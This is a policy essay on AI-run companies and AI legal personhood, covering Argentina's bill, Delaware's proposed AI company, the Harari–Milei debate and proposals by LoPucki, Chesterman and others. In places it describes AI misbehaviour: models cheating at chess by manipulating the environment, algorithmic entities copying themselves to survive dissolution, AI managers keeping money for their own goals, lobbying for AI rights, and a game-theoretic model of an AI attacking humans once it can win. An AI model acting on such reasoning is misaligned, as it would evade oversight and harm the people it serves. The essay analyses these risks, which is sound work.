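# AI-Run Companies and AI Legal Persons: How They Could Gain Economic and Political Power, and What Law Could Limit

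## AI-run companies and the routes from wealth to power

At the end of May 2026, the Argentine government sent its Congress a bill that would recognise companies that have no employees and operate through AI systems. In June, a committee in Delaware, the leading US state for incorporation, proposed a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage, the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware reported.

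An AI-run company is one in which an AI system makes the operating decisions, whoever owns it. Businesses run by humans have long built up wealth and spent part of it on politics. The two drafts made it a practical rather than an academic question whether AI-run companies could do the same, with fewer humans in a position to stop them, and what law could do to limit this.

An AI agent is software that acts to achieve a set goal without routine human supervision. Such agents already conclude trades and negotiate digital contracts on people's behalf (Chesterman 2026, in *From Slaves to Synths?*). According to a column in the South African outlet Daily Maverick, the AI developer Anthropic reported by mid-2026 that its models could complete, unaided, tasks that would take a skilled person most of a day, up from tasks of about four minutes in early 2024. Those tasks are self-contained and mostly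 in software, so the figure is weak evidence about whether an agent could run a business for a year.

### Legal persons, and who stands behind them

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Chesterman writes that most legal systems recognise two kinds. Natural persons are recognised because they are human. Juridical persons are non-human entities to which the law gives certain rights and duties. Companies are the usual example, but juridical persons also include temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador. Since a river can be a legal person, legal personhood does not require the ability to think. Chesterman accepts that a state could make an AI system a legal person, and expects that other states would then probably recognise that status, but he argues that no state should grant it at present.

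Legal personhood lets a company own a warehouse, sign a lease, borrow, sue a supplier and be sued. The company also outlives its founders. When a founder dies, her heirs inherit her shares, but the company keeps the warehouse, the lease and the bank balance.

Companies usually have limited liability, which means their owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Someone who puts $10,000 into a company that fails owing $1 million loses only the $10,000. Courts can make an exception and "pierce the corporate veil", which means making the owners pay, where someone has used the company to commit fraud or injustice.

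Owning a company is separate from running it. Owners (shareholders in a corporation, members in a limited liability company or LLC) have the claim on the profits, while managers decide what to buy, sell and sign. In a corner shop one person does both, but in a large listed company most shareholders never make an operating decision. An AI can take the manager's role, which adds the possibility that the owner keeps every legal power but stops using any of them, approving whatever the system recommends. The system then has de facto control, meaning the power to decide what a company does, whether or not the law recognises whoever holds that power.

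### One shop, three arrangements

Public argument about AI and companies tends to confuse three things: an AI that is a legal person, a company with no human owner or controller, and a human-owned company that an AI runs. One example is the June 2026 exchange between Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Daily Maverick reports that Milei, in the *Financial Times*, described a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would own and operate, with human shareholders optional. Harari replied under the headline "We must not grant AI agents legal personhood". But according to *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, on the Argentine news site iProfesional, Milei's bill would give the rights, duties and assets to the company and would not make any AI program a person. An AI agent cannot own shares unless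 the law lets it own property, so Milei's description went further than that reading of his bill.

An online shop that sells bicycle lights can illustrate all three. An AI agent chooses the suppliers, sets prices, writes the adverts and answers complaints. The shop has $150,000 in assets and makes $30,000 a year. Then a bad batch of batteries starts several fires, and customers win $400,000 in damages.

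**A human owns the company and an AI runs it.** The owner can withdraw the profits or leave them in the business, and the AI has no claim on them. Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company, or AIC, has this structure. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, provides for one member, who takes the profits and losses, and an AI agent as manager. The owner can stop the business by switching off the agent, and the draft would require applicants to swear that they have the technical ability to do so.

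For the fires, the company pays out its $150,000, the customers are left $250,000 short, and Marta keeps her house unless a court finds a reason to hold her personally liable. Under the Delaware proposal, that reason would be failing to keep the company adequately funded, or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, according to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Neither is a neutral source, because John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

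**No human owns or controls the company.** Without Marta, the company still owns the inventory and the bank account, but nobody holds a share in it, or its only shareholder is another company that no human owns or controls. The law professor Lynn LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity that an algorithm controls and no human controls. Nobody draws a dividend, so the profits accumulate in the company. There is no owner to shut the shop down, so courts, regulators or creditors would have to do it, or in practice perhaps the bank or the firm that hosts the software.

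The customers are worse off here than under Marta, even though the shop has the same $150,000. If a court pierces the veil, it finds no owner behind it, so the customers would have to pursue whoever built, funded or configured the system on some other legal ground. Argentina's Senate faced this problem when it debated what should happen if the harm exceeds an automated company's assets. According to iProfesional, University of Buenos Aires researchers who analyzed the bill added that people too far removed from the consequences of automated decisions have less reason to pay for supervision.

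Under an old account that Chesterman calls the aggregate theory, a company is shorthand for a group of people who have agreed to act as one, so a company with no people in it is hard to make sense of. Under the rival concession theory, a company exists because the state created it, so a legislature could create one with no people in it. Current Argentine law is closer to the aggregate theory because, according to El Cronista, it does not provide for a company without persons, whether humans or other entities that humans represent.

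**The AI is itself a person.** In this case the shop needs no company. The AI holds the bank account, signs with the suppliers and owns the profits. It also owes the $400,000, but can pay only $150,000. The developer gains a new defence, which Chesterman illustrates with a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, but making the car liable would be an empty formality if it owned nothing.

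How easily a state can shut down an AI legal person depends on which kind of person the law considers it to be. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes corporate persons, which states create and may dissolve at their discretion, from natural persons, whose fundamental rights no state may revoke. If the law treated the shop's AI as a corporate person, shutting it down would raise no special legal difficulty. If the law recognised it as a natural person, the state would have to justify the shutdown by weighing the AI's rights against human safety. Alexander and Simon think a reversible suspension that kept the system's stored state intact would nearly always pass that test, but permanent deletion might not. They do not think current systems qualify as natural persons.

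Their argument concerns what the state is allowed to do, but what it can do in practice is less certain. Striking a company off the register does not switch off the program that ran it, and the Buenos Aires researchers point out that AI systems can be copied and run in several places at once. A dissolved bicycle-light company would lose its right to the bank account, but the software that ran it could be managing a different company the same afternoon.

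### From earnings to influence

The fear that AI-run companies could gain political power depends on five steps happening in sequence: the company earns money, retains it, reinvests it, spends some of it on influence, and obtains rules that favour it. Each step can fail, and the reasons differ from step to step.

*Earning.* An AI-run shop has to make a profit while its rivals can rent the same AI. If they do, competition passes most of the savings to customers, and the model's supplier may take much of the rest. Liability can also keep a business from launching. Daily Maverick repeats a story from the investor Dave Blundin about a large asset manager that has built a highly accurate AI adviser but won't deploy it in the United States for fear of lawsuits over its rare mistakes. This is an anecdote from someone with an interest in looser rules, but it is plausible that liability has this effect.

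*Retaining.* Every dividend Marta takes, and every tax bill, leaves the company with less to build on. The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. If a company starts with capital $W_0$, earns a yearly return $r$ after tax and keeps a share $b$ of its profits, then after $t$ years it has

$$W_t = W_0(1 + br)^t.$$

A shop that starts with $150,000, earns 20% a year and keeps all its profits has about $5.75 million after twenty years. If Marta withdraws half the profits each year, it has about $1 million. Very few businesses earn 20% for two decades, so the comparison matters more than the totals. An ownerless company keeps all its profits by default. Many human-owned companies also go years without paying a dividend, but their shareholders can eventually ask for one.

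*Reinvesting.* The formula assumes that the company can always reinvest its money at the same return, but the market for bicycle lights is small. To keep growing, the agent would have to enter new trades or buy other firms. Law can restrict this quite directly by limiting a company's purposes, closing certain industries to it or giving it an expiry date. Delaware's proposal excludes banking, and the programme would lapse after 30 months.

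*Spending on influence.* An agent instructed to maximise the shop's profits has a reason to lobby against a costly battery-safety rule, even if it doesn't want power. Human-run companies do this all the time. An attentive owner could forbid it. Lawmakers could require disclosure or restrict the spending, although in the United States companies' existing political rights would limit how far a ban could go.

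*Obtaining favourable rules.* Money buys access and advertising more dependably than it buys legislation, because opponents also spend, voters object, and governments change their minds. Argentina's government changed its mind on this bill after objections in the Senate. By 19 August 2026 it had agreed that automated companies must have a responsible human, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported. This is only mild evidence of resilience, since the legislature did not face a lobby of rich AI-run companies, which might exist the next time the question comes up.

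Political spending, the last step, also feeds back into the earlier ones. A lower corporate tax raises $r$, a rule that lets companies do without human owners pushes $b$ towards 1, and a wider list of permitted purposes gives companies more ways to spend their money. Most of the safeguards along the chain are laws, and the purpose of the political spending is to change laws. A safeguard that holds against small AI-run companies may therefore fail against large ones, so the timing of safeguards matters as well as their content.

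None of the five steps requires the AI to be a legal person. Marta's shop could go through all of them with a human owner on the register throughout. She could stop the process by taking the money out or refusing to fund the lobbying, but only if she monitors what the agent does. If she signs whatever it drafts, her shop behaves much like the ownerless one, except that the customers whose garages burned have someone to sue.

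### Where the disagreement lies

There are three positions on what the law should do. Harari, Chesterman and others would refuse AI systems legal status, arguing that it lets the humans responsible for a system escape the consequences of what it does. Milei, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez would give AI-run companies a legal form because they expect AI agents to do business anyway and want an identifiable entity that authorities can monitor, fine and dissolve. A third view is that control matters more than legal status, so legal limits on ownership, spending and holding office should depend on who or what actually makes a company's decisions.

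## The case against legal personhood for AI

Harari had argued against AI legal personhood for months before Milei announced his bill. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs, change the local culture and probably serve corporations or governments in the United States or China. According to the business writer Bernard Marr, Harari said every leader would have to decide whether to recognise these immigrants as legal persons. He worried about what an AI system could do with the rights to hold property, file lawsuits and speak freely, and did not claim that such systems have minds.

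### What personhood would unlock

Harari's reply to Milei appeared in the *Financial Times* on 8 June. In the Italian version, *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), Harari writes that a non-human company, with an AI making every decision, could own assets, hire staff, trade across borders, sue people and donate to political campaigns. His central image, included in the extracts in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026), is of personhood as a general-purpose key. A legislature might grant personhood so that AI agents can start businesses, which Harari expects to create a great deal of wealth, but it would also give those agents access to the financial and political systems.

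Legislatures can grant a narrower form of personhood, since, as Chesterman points out, a non-human legal person need not have the full set of rights. A state could let an AI system own a delivery van but forbid it to make political donations. This would be harder in the United States, where companies already have constitutional protections. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) lists freedom from unreasonable searches, equal protection of the laws, free speech and the right to spend money on political campaigns. A state might not be able to withhold these protections from a new kind of company.

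LoPucki explains more exactly than Harari why an AI system would need legal personhood. A program with no company behind it can already do harm, for instance by encrypting people's files and collecting the ransom in bitcoin, but it would struggle to spend the money. It needs an identity to lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. Creating a false human identity takes fraud, somebody may expose it at any time, and a business partner will eventually want to meet the person. A company is lawful and cheap, and it can send a different employee to each meeting without seeming odd. So a program could steal without legal status, but building up wealth openly and spending it on politics would be much harder.

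Shawn Bayern, the law professor whose LLC work LoPucki builds on, thought this proved little, because any program can get the same access through one willing human who owns a company and signs whatever the program proposes. LoPucki answers that the human is still a restraint, because even the most unscrupulous owner will refuse to do some things, whereas an algorithm is limited only by its design. Without the human, the company also becomes harder to deter and easier to copy.

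### Whom punishment deters

Harari's best-known argument is that an AI chief executive would not fear prison. In the passages that La Nación printed, he says that a human chief executive has both a corporate and a biological nature. As a corporate being, she wants the company to succeed and fears bankruptcy, but as a biological being, she cares more about her own freedom and fears ten years in a cell. An AI chief executive would have only the corporate nature. Since bankruptcy would amount to its disappearance, Harari presumes that it would do anything to avoid going bankrupt.

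Harari cites a 2025 report by Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, as evidence. According to *AI Legal Personhood*, Ratopati's translation of his full article, advanced models playing a powerful chess engine repeatedly cheated by manipulating the game environment when they would almost certainly have lost by playing fairly. This is fair evidence that some models break rules to reach a goal, but poor evidence about punishment, because in Harari's account the models that cheated faced no consequences.

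LoPucki also points to deterrents other than prison. A controller's colleagues, friends and relatives can shame her out of a plan that is merely abhorrent. A human who uses a company to prepare a bombing risks her own life, but an algorithmic entity has no human controller and risks only what it spends on the attempt.

Courts cannot jail ordinary companies either, as Milei replied within days. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports his argument that fines, confiscation and dissolution would deter an AI that values its own survival or resources.

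A little arithmetic shows where each side is right. Suppose that breaking a rule would gain a company $G$, that the authorities would catch it with probability $p$, and that they would then fine it $F$. A manager who cares only about the company's money obeys if

$$pF > G.$$

The fine cannot take more than the company has. The bicycle-light shop has $150,000. Suppose its AI manager could save $40,000 by buying untested batteries, with a one-in-five chance of being caught. Even a fine of the full $150,000 would have an expected cost of $30,000, which is less than the savings, so no fine would deter the manager. Dissolving the company might, because it would also take away future profits. If those are worth another $100,000, the expected loss rises to $50,000 and the manager buys the tested batteries.

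If the shop owes its suppliers $140,000 and expects no profits, it has only $10,000 left to lose. The expected penalty is then $2,000, so almost any illegal saving is worth the risk. Harari is right about bankruptcy, but the cause is limited liability, and Marta would face the same figures if she ran the shop herself. The prospect of prison might still deter her, because it doesn't shrink with the company's bank balance, but an AI manager doesn't face prison.

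On this reasoning, the humans inside a company provide most of the deterrence when it is small, nearly insolvent or tempted by a gain that is large relative to its assets. When it is rich and solvent, fines and dissolution can provide much of the deterrence. This weakens Harari's argument in the case that matters most to it, since a company with enough money to sway a government also has a lot to lose. The same reasoning supports his argument about the many small companies that an AI agent could set up with almost no assets.

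All of this assumes that an AI manager would try to avoid losses to the company. Harari and Milei both suppose that it would avoid dissolution for its own sake. LoPucki thinks an algorithmic entity would value survival only as a means to whatever goal its creator had set. A penalty could then steer it away from one method, but nothing could deter it from the goal. That is enough for most business regulation, which would aim to stop the shop from selling lights that catch fire, not from selling lights at all. It is not enough when the goal itself is criminal, and LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to prosper first in crime, where having no body to arrest is the greatest advantage. One of his examples is an anonymous company that matches hired killers with customers.

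Neither Harari's article nor LoPucki's passage on deterrence gives figures for how much corporate crime the threat of prison prevents, and the case for refusing AI legal personhood would be stronger with them. People also obstruct crimes without being threatened. An accountant may refuse to sign the accounts, or a warehouse worker may call the fire inspector, and a company that needs fewer people has fewer who can do this.

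Refusing personhood to AI would not by itself ensure that a human could be imprisoned for a company's crimes. In a statement reproduced in HITRECORD's *Should AI have legal personhood*, Harari contrasts AI persons with today's corporations, which "still have humans on their boards", but LoPucki argues that American law does not always require human board members. A human owner may also avoid prison if she told an AI system only to maximise returns and it committed a crime, because prosecutors might be unable to prove that she intended the crime. The prison argument therefore counts against any company in which no human answers for the decisions, whether or not the AI is a legal person.

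### Finding an algorithmic entity and closing it

Fines and dissolution work only on a company that the authorities can find. LoPucki describes an investigator trying to learn who controls a Delaware corporation. The founding document names an incorporator and a registered agent, but both may be a firm that forms companies for strangers, and neither has to know who controls the company. Some places do record shareholders, but the shareholders may be companies in two other countries, which may keep no such records. The controller may also have bought a "shelf company", formed in advance for resale, from a seller who kept no record of the buyer.

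These were the rules in 2018, and the search would be easier where a government has since tightened them. LoPucki thought disclosure was probably the best method of detection. If every company had to name the humans who ultimately own or control it, an algorithmic entity would have to disclose what it was or commit fraud by naming a false owner. Investigators say that front men usually confess when the police confront them. But he was not hopeful. A bill to require such disclosure had by then been before the US Congress for nine years. The international standard on the subject also assumed that every company is ultimately owned or controlled by a human, so it had no category for a company that isn't.

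Copying makes the problem worse, because an algorithmic entity could register a second company, copy its software there and carry on if a court dissolved the first. When LoPucki wrote, Delaware would form a company within an hour for $1,000, and Arizona charged $50 for an ordinary filing. A human who tried this would have to recruit someone to run each company or run them all herself, and running them all would give a court grounds to treat them as one. A court might be able to apply the same reasoning to identical copies of one program, if it knew about them.

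LoPucki also imagines ten jurisdictions that are each considering a ban on algorithmic entities, with a 90% chance of adoption in each. An entity with a copy in all ten can expect one to survive. More precisely, if the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

and with fifty jurisdictions at the same odds it is above 99%. Governments that copied one another's bans would bring these figures down. But the surviving company could usually go on trading in the places that had banned it, which is why LoPucki thinks that bans would achieve little until nearly every jurisdiction had one.

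Politics is another obstacle to repeal. In an interview with *The Economist*, reported in Ámbito's *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei*, Harari asked what would happen if an AI controlled the richest corporation in a country and gave politicians money in return for more rights for AIs. Taking those rights away would then require the votes of the same politicians. Chesterman makes a similar point from legal history, in which the category of legal persons has grown slowly and rarely shrunk.

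At its extreme, this process could produce what Harari calls an AI-state. Historians call the Dutch East India Company a company-state because it governed an Asian empire from Batavia, now Jakarta, for the benefit of its shareholders. According to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he warned that countries which make AIs legal persons could end up with a population ruled by non-human corporations, which would be unprecedented. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, and his article omits most of the steps between donating to campaigns and running a government. His argument about timing does not depend on this outcome. If personhood is easy to grant and very hard to withdraw, a legislature that waits can still grant it later, while one that goes first may be unable to reverse its decision.

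### The humans who would still be there

Chesterman worries less about companies with nobody behind them than about the people behind an AI legal person, who would escape liability. Personhood, he writes, "could enable human actors to hide behind synthetic fronts". Courts and creditors can usually trace a company's decisions to its managers and shareholders, but an AI system's decisions may be opaque even to its makers. If an AI were the legal person, the protection that investors get from limited liability would extend to engineers and developers who built a system to act on its own and then disclaimed control of it. LoPucki lists this among the reasons people would create algorithmic entities.

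Suppose that the developer of the bicycle-light AI gives it $5,000 and its independence. If the batteries catch fire, customers may have a $400,000 claim against an AI that can pay only $5,000. A businesswoman can already attempt something similar by putting a risky trade into a company with very little money. But a court that recognizes what she has done can hold her liable as the owner, and the AI person has no owner. A legislature could solve much of this problem by requiring the AI to hold insurance, so the objection is strongest against personhood without any funding rule.

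Chesterman also thinks that commerce doesn't require AI systems to be legal persons. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute in the United States, an electronic agent can conclude a valid contract without being a person. The law attributes the agent's mistakes to the user, just as it would attribute the user's own writing errors.

After Davos, a specialist in legal identity asked, in Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, what the alternative was. Chesterman's alternative is to strengthen existing liability law by making code traceable to its makers, imposing strict duties of oversight, and requiring financial security against the harm a system might do. A state could also reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions by statute, or let AI systems act on behalf of humans but never in their own name.

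He would reconsider legal personhood for AI if a system ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability, but he sees no evidence of that so far. He also accepts that legislatures could, if necessary, create company structures for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability is transparent and the rules that bind other companies apply.

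## The case for giving AI-run companies a legal form

Chesterman concedes that legislatures could create company structures for AI systems if necessary. Supporters of a legal form think these structures are necessary, because a government can do more about a registered company than about a program that nobody is responsible for.

### Argentina's offer

Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, made their case in "Argentina invites AI to free itself", published in the *Financial Times* on 4 June 2026. Compact's *The Meaning of Milei’s AI Gamble* dates the article to 3 June, and the blog aicounsel's *Law, Updated, Plus Machine* (2026) dates it to 5 June. But Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) covered it on 4 June, and EFE confirms that date in ABC Color's *Milei entra en una disputa con Harari por su defensa* (2026).

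The article begins with the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, which Milei credits with introducing limited liability. This let investors back risky ventures without staking everything they owned, and he argues that companies run by AI agents need the same protection. Infobae's *Javier Milei defendió en el Financial Times el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) lists his three promises: to leave AI unregulated in Argentina, to create a "non-human corporation" with full legal personality and limited liability, and to offer low corporate taxes with a free choice of governance law. Sturzenegger had suggested in April that the country could host 50 million autonomous agents, all paying tax there, so the proposal was meant to attract investment as well as to address accountability.

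The only restriction reported in elDiarioAR's *Milei pidió que las big tech se instalen en Argentina* is that companies must declare their final beneficiaries, to prevent money laundering. This is an odd safeguard when a company doesn't need human shareholders, because one that no human owns may have no final beneficiary to declare.

aicounsel also picks out a court case that Milei used, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that governs itself through code on a blockchain, and the US case exposed participants in one to personal liability. Milei is right that this would frighten investors. But it helps the people whom such an organisation harms, because they can pursue the participants' own money. A legal form would have protected the participants and left the victims with whatever the organisation held.

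### Milei's reply to Harari

Milei answered Harari on 18 June in an official statement, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). His main argument is that a company has its own net worth and gathers all of a business's legal relationships in one place, so victims can identify something to claim against. This matters more if AI-run firms are riskier than others, as Harari says. If an AI cheated him, Milei would rather have a claim on a company's net worth than no protection at all. Courts could dissolve such a company, seize its assets or hold it liable, and it would face the same penalties as a company whose human managers had done wrong.

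Whether this helps the victims depends on how much they could recover without the company. If Marta sold bicycle lights in her own name, customers with a $400,000 claim could pursue her savings and her house. Once she forms a company, they can usually collect only its $150,000. If the seller were a program with a cryptocurrency wallet and no known owner, they would probably get nothing, so a company would leave them much better off. Milei's argument works for that last case. If an identifiable human is already behind the software, a new limited-liability company takes protection away from victims unless the law also requires capital or insurance.

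Milei also says that humans exploit loopholes, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies even after Enron, the US energy trader that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. But American authorities relied on penalties against individuals rather than the company. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, went to prison, and Congress made executives personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for doing so falsely. The Enron case therefore supports keeping the corporate form, but it also supports requiring companies to have humans who can be punished.

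Milei's argument is stronger when he points out a tension in Harari's. If an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, he replies, it has more at stake than a human who faces prison, and should be more careful. As the bicycle-light shop's figures showed, this holds only while the company has enough left to lose.

Milei then argues that AI will lower the barriers to starting a business, leading to more and smaller firms, and that legal personality could be an "antidote" to concentration. This fits badly with his argument about deterrence. Fines would deter a thousand companies with $5,000 each much less than they would deter one company with $5 million. And if the same AI system runs all thousand, control over the money is as concentrated as before.

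Milei objects to Harari's comparison with the Dutch East India Company on the grounds that the state had given that company an army, territory to administer and the right to make treaties. An ordinary company has none of these, and Milei fears governments more than companies because only governments hold a monopoly of power. The distinction is real, although his own *Financial Times* article had offered the same company as a model. His objection also leaves out the more ordinary danger that a company without an army can still pay for political campaigns.

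### Delaware's version

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reach a similar conclusion from American law. Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that several states' laws do not clearly rule out a company run by an AI agent with no human in charge. The two infer that a ban would probably fail, and that if the United States gives such businesses no lawful way to operate, they will move offshore or onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court. Legal recognition would give courts a defined entity to hold liable for damages.

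Their proposal explains better than Milei's how anyone would find out that a company had broken the law, which has to happen before a court can dissolve it. An AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is a test entity. Officials could suspend it, revoke its authorisation or ask a court to dissolve it. The Buenos Aires Herald reports that Milei thinks personhood would give the authorities the power to monitor these companies, among other powers. But he doesn't say in his official statement who would do the monitoring, and his first promise to investors was an absence of regulation.

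The argument about businesses moving offshore is weaker. An operator who accepts a log, a capital requirement and a review by the state's attorney general probably would not have moved to an anonymous network anyway, and the operators who would move have no reason to apply to Delaware's programme. Legislators might still learn a good deal from the programme about how AI-run companies fail, although the companies in it would be the best-behaved ones.

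### Which AI did it?

The arguments so far depend on a court being able to tell who acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that identifying who acted will often be the hardest part when AI agents are involved. They imagine a woman in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, calls in cheaper models from another developer and consults a network-mapping service. Three months later FBI agents arrive because her home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. By then the cheaper models no longer exist, the mapping service claims that it only relays its users' data, and nobody recognises the version of the assistant that approved the connection.

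The FBI agents need to find out which human was responsible for the AI that approved the connection, and which AI it was. Arbel and colleagues call the first "thin" identity, which means tying each action of an AI to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Banks already do something similar when they check who their customers are. They call the second "thick" identity, where "an AI" means a lasting unit with a coherent set of goals. Such a unit doesn't correspond to a particular computer, since one conversation can run on chips in several countries, or to a particular model, since copies of the same model can work for rival companies.

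Many legal scholars would be satisfied with the first kind. Arbel and colleagues quote one of them, the law professor Jack Balkin, who thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans. They reply that AI agents already make countless decisions that no human reviews, and sometimes pursue goals that neither their developers nor their users chose. Punishing a human does little good if that person could not have prevented the harm. A penalty that sets back the AI's own goals might work, whether or not the AI is conscious, but only if it is applied to the right AI.

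Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its distinctive feature is a secure digital certificate, without which no action legally counts as the company's. If Marta's shop were an A-corp, it would work like this:

1. Marta registers as the owner and gives the certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager lets a purchasing agent spend, say, up to $2,000 a week with approved suppliers.
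3. The purchasing agent orders batteries, and the order carries the A-corp's certificate.
4. If the batteries catch fire, investigators trace the order through the certificate to the A-corp, and through the register to Marta. She could be liable if she could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The argument for thick identity is more speculative than the one for thin identity, and depends on the "resource constraint thesis". Whatever an AI agent is trying to do, it needs money, energy and above all computing power, without which it cannot run. If AIs can hold these resources only through A-corps, a manager that gives wide permissions to an AI with different goals risks losing everything it needs. The manager therefore has a reason to grant permissions sparingly, audit its subordinates and test new copies before trusting them.

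Some managers will get this wrong. Their A-corps will waste money, lose business to better-run rivals and eventually be unable to pay for computing power. In the long run, the surviving A-corps should be those whose most powerful AIs share a coherent set of goals. A court could then treat the A-corp as the wrongdoer without working out which of its many AI copies made the decision. If the A-corp had to pay damages, the AIs with the most authority over it would lose resources they wanted for their own purposes, so they would take precautions even if they cared nothing for the law.

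A court that dissolves an A-corp can deal with copying better than LoPucki's investigators could. Copies of the company's software may survive elsewhere, but they no longer have a certificate that lets them spend its money. To start again, they need new capital and another human willing to register as the owner.

No field evidence supports the theory yet, and the selection argument gives its supporters some reason for concern. Competition would favour A-corps that are coherent and good at holding on to resources. It would favour lawful ones only if the authorities catch most violations, and there is no obvious reason it would favour ones that pay generous dividends. Marta wants profits, but her manager may want to keep the money for its own goals. The manager has less reason to guard the account if she can empty it whenever she likes. But if she can't, she is an owner mainly in name, and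 the A-corp retains its earnings much as an ownerless company would.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Two of the same authors, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, earlier made a more radical proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that AIs themselves should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, because this would make humans safer. They are concerned about a future AI that can plan over long periods and has goals that people don't share.

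They model the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by betraying the other, even though both would be better off if neither did. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack it, which here means permanently disempowering or destroying it. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their order matters. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

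| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the humans leave the AI alone, it gets 3 by leaving them alone and 4 by attacking. If the humans attack, it gets 0 by not attacking and 1 by attacking. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans, so both attack and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by leaving each other alone.

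Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would change little. One reason is that even if humans always respected this right, the AI would still be choosing between 3 and 4 in the table.

Property and contract rights are different because they make trade possible. An AI that cannot own its wages or sue for them has no reason to work for a promise of payment. Suppose that with enforceable contracts each side gains $s$ from trade every year, and values each year's gain at a fraction $\delta$ of the previous year's. Lasting peace is then worth

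$$3 + \frac{s}{1-\delta}.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.9$, this comes to 5, which is more than the 4 from a surprise attack. The yearly gain is small, and peace is worth more than attacking only because that gain continues. An AI that cared much less about the future, with $\delta = 0.5$, would value peace at 3.4, so it would attack.

Even when the payoffs are good, trade doesn't remove the danger of war, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (a payoff of 1 rather than 0). Peace and war are now both stable outcomes, where before only war was. Which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other, and a history of contracts kept by both sides would presumably make peace more likely.

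### When the AI no longer needs the bargain

The calculation changes as the AI gets richer. Let $w$ be the value of what it owns, $g$ the value of its future trade with humans, $h$ the value of what humans own, and $p$ the chance that an attack would succeed. Suppose a failed attack costs the AI everything, while a successful one lets it keep its own wealth and take the humans' but ends the trade. Peace is better for the AI when $w + g > p(w + h)$, or

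$$(1-p)w + g > ph.$$

An AI with $w = 50$, $g = 30$ and a 30% chance of success, facing humans with $h = 100$, keeps the peace because the left side is 65 and the right side is 30. If it becomes ten times richer, with $w = 500$, and nothing else changes, the left side rises to 380 and peace is safer, as we would expect from Salib and Goldstein's argument. But an AI that rich may have bought its own power stations, factories and security. If its chance of success has risen to 90% and it needs so little from humans that $g$ has fallen to 5, the left side is 55 and the right side is 90, so it attacks.

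So wealth alone does not break the bargain. What breaks it is wealth that the AI has turned into self-sufficiency and the power to win. At the limit, where an attack is certain to succeed, peace requires $g > h$. Economists would point out that a party which is better at everything can still gain from trade, and so it can, but here the gain has to exceed the value of everything humans own. (The inequality ignores the damage that a war would do to the AI's own property, which would favour peace.)

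Property rights may deter an AI from revolt, but they don't deter it from lobbying, and they give it money to lobby with. A company that lobbies and fails loses only what it spent, not everything it owns. If an AI-run company can spend $1 million for a 10% chance of a rule worth $20 million, the expected benefit is $2 million, twice the cost, so it should spend the money however much property it owns.

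Humans have to keep their side of the bargain too. Milei reassures his critics that the state can dissolve an AI-run company or take its assets. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires the AI to believe that the state will not do this merely because the AI has become rich. The two positions are compatible if the state does either only for proven wrongdoing, under rules the AI can predict. Those limits would give an AI a reason to obey the law, but they would also prevent a government from closing a company that had become alarmingly powerful without breaking any law, which is the case Harari worries about most.

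### Special form or no law at all?

AI-run businesses could also be regulated under existing law, an option that Milei and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez all leave out. Milei presents the choice as one between a company that courts can reach and an AI that they cannot, while Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present it as one between their sandbox and a futile ban. The programmer Maximiliano Firtman made part of this objection in the Buenos Aires Times (2026), arguing that non-human corporations already exist as ordinary legal entities and that AI can flourish without a new kind of entity.

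A legislature could require any company that hands its operating decisions to an AI to keep a log, hold enough capital or insurance, and name a human who answers for it. These are roughly Delaware's safeguards, and none of them depends on what the entity is called. Argentina moved in this direction in August when it agreed that automated companies must have a responsible human. Thin identity, which ties an agent's actions to a human, may not even require a company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that other proposals, such as identification codes for AI systems, could provide it.

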